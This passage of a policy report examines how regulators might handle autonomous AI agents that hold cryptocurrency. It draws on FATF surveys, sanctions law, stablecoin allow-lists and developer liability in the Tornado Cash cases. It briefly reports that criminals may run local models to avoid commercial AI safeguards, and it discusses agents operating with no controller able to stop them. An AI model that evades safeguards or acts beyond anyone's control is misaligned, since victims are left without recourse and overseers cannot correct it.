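The agent has no operator to command, so the customer and the police have to turn to the companies it deals with. FATF says that with unhosted wallets there is "no entity with whom to cooperate or coerce". It advises investigators to trace the coins to where someone might cash them out, set alerts on the address, and combine the ledger with evidence from the physical world. For an agent, that evidence might include a hosting bill or the account it uses to reach its language model. A court could order the host to shut the agent down and an exchange to hold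 any coins that arrive, but it could not make the Ethereum network return the $20,000.

The government could also sanction the agent's address, which would forbid Americans to sell the agent anything, including computing, even if nobody could seize its ether. *Van Loon* wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because the sanctions would target coins rather than an unchangeable contract, but the Treasury would still have to show a foreign interest in the coins. Hosts outside American reach could keep serving the agent.

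FATF already has a category that resembles this third agent. In July, FATF (2026) divided decentralized finance (financial services that run on smart contracts) into services with identifiable controllers, services whose controllers are hard to identify, and truly decentralized services. Its standards apply only to the first two groups. If the anonymous developer could still update the agent, it would resemble a service with a hidden controller, so the rules might apply in principle without anyone to enforce them against. The comparison is imperfect because these categories concern businesses that serve others, and an agent may only be spending its own money.

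Governments have made little progress even in regulating decentralized finance services. Of 142 jurisdictions that answered FATF's survey, 132 had identified none in their territory that fell under FATF's standards, and only two had licensed or registered one.

### Tighter rules and their costs

The main argument for regulating self-held wallets more tightly is that nobody has to report a suspicious payment between two of them. FATF calls this a "structural gap". Of the 66 jurisdictions in its survey that rated the risk of such payments, 58 rated it high. But only 31 of 133 jurisdictions collected and assessed figures on how common these payments are, so the ratings rest on limited evidence.

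Criminals also move their money when companies start to block it. FATF describes a Cambodian financial group that launched its own dollar stablecoin and advertised it as immune to freezing, after another issuer froze more than $29 million in a wallet linked to the group.

Thresholds like those in the FinCEN proposal and the EU rule would miss many agents. One OpenLife agent's monthly allowance, about $450, could leave an exchange in a single transfer below either threshold. The exchange might check a larger transfer, but it would not check what the agent later did with the money.

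An allow-list would restrict agents much more than a blacklist does. No address could use the stablecoin until the issuer had approved it, so an agent could not get around the restriction by creating new addresses. FATF reports that Hong Kong lets companies applying for a stablecoin licence start with an allow-list, but expects them to plan other safeguards in case they later admit unapproved addresses. The agent could still use ether or a coin without an allow-list.

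An allow-list would also require millions of ordinary people to identify themselves before they could receive a payment. If someone stole the issuer's list of names and wallet addresses, they could look up each person's past and future payments on the public ledger for as long as that person kept the address. A leaked bank statement covers a limited period, and the bank can close the account. According to DL News, De Boer also raises privacy in the Pertsev case, saying that his appeal draws attention to EU privacy law.

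Free-software developers object to being held liable for what others do with their published code. In a brief supporting Storm, the DeFi Education Fund warned that upholding his conviction would give the government "unlimited power to prosecute any software developer" whose code others misuse. ElizaOS's developers, for example, give away a toolkit that a stranger might use to build a fraudulent agent. If developers were liable for every such agent, few would publish toolkits, even ones that make agents safer.

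That is a good argument for protecting people who only publish code. It is weaker for someone who also runs the service, takes fees from it and knows what its users are doing. The Tornado Cash cases are difficult partly because the two sides disagree about how much the developers did beyond publishing. At Storm's April hearing, the Fund's chief executive accused the government of misrepresenting how a user interface works, according to Protos' *Judge can’t decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted*. A prosecutor also seemed to imply that people whose coins had mixed with criminals' coins might be liable themselves. A rule that broad could put someone at risk for using a mixer to hide their salary from a neighbour.

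Storm's supporters want Congress to settle the question. According to Crypto Valley Journal, members of both parties introduced a bill in February 2026 to protect code developers from criminal prosecution. If such a law also covered people who launch an agent and then give up control of it, victims of the third agent could not pursue its developer, even if they found that person. A narrower law could protect people who publish the code but still hold whoever launches the agent responsible for it.

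FATF's July update names AI agents as tools that criminals may use to find flaws in smart contracts and plan attacks. It warns that criminals can avoid the safeguards of commercial AI services by running downloadable models on their own processors, and it urges authorities to develop their own AI skills for investigations. Those warnings assume that the agent is being used by a criminal whom the police could in principle arrest. Wu's question of who is accountable when an agent acts for nobody in particular is harder. Only the agent's builders can make it easier in advance, by keeping a way to stop the agent.
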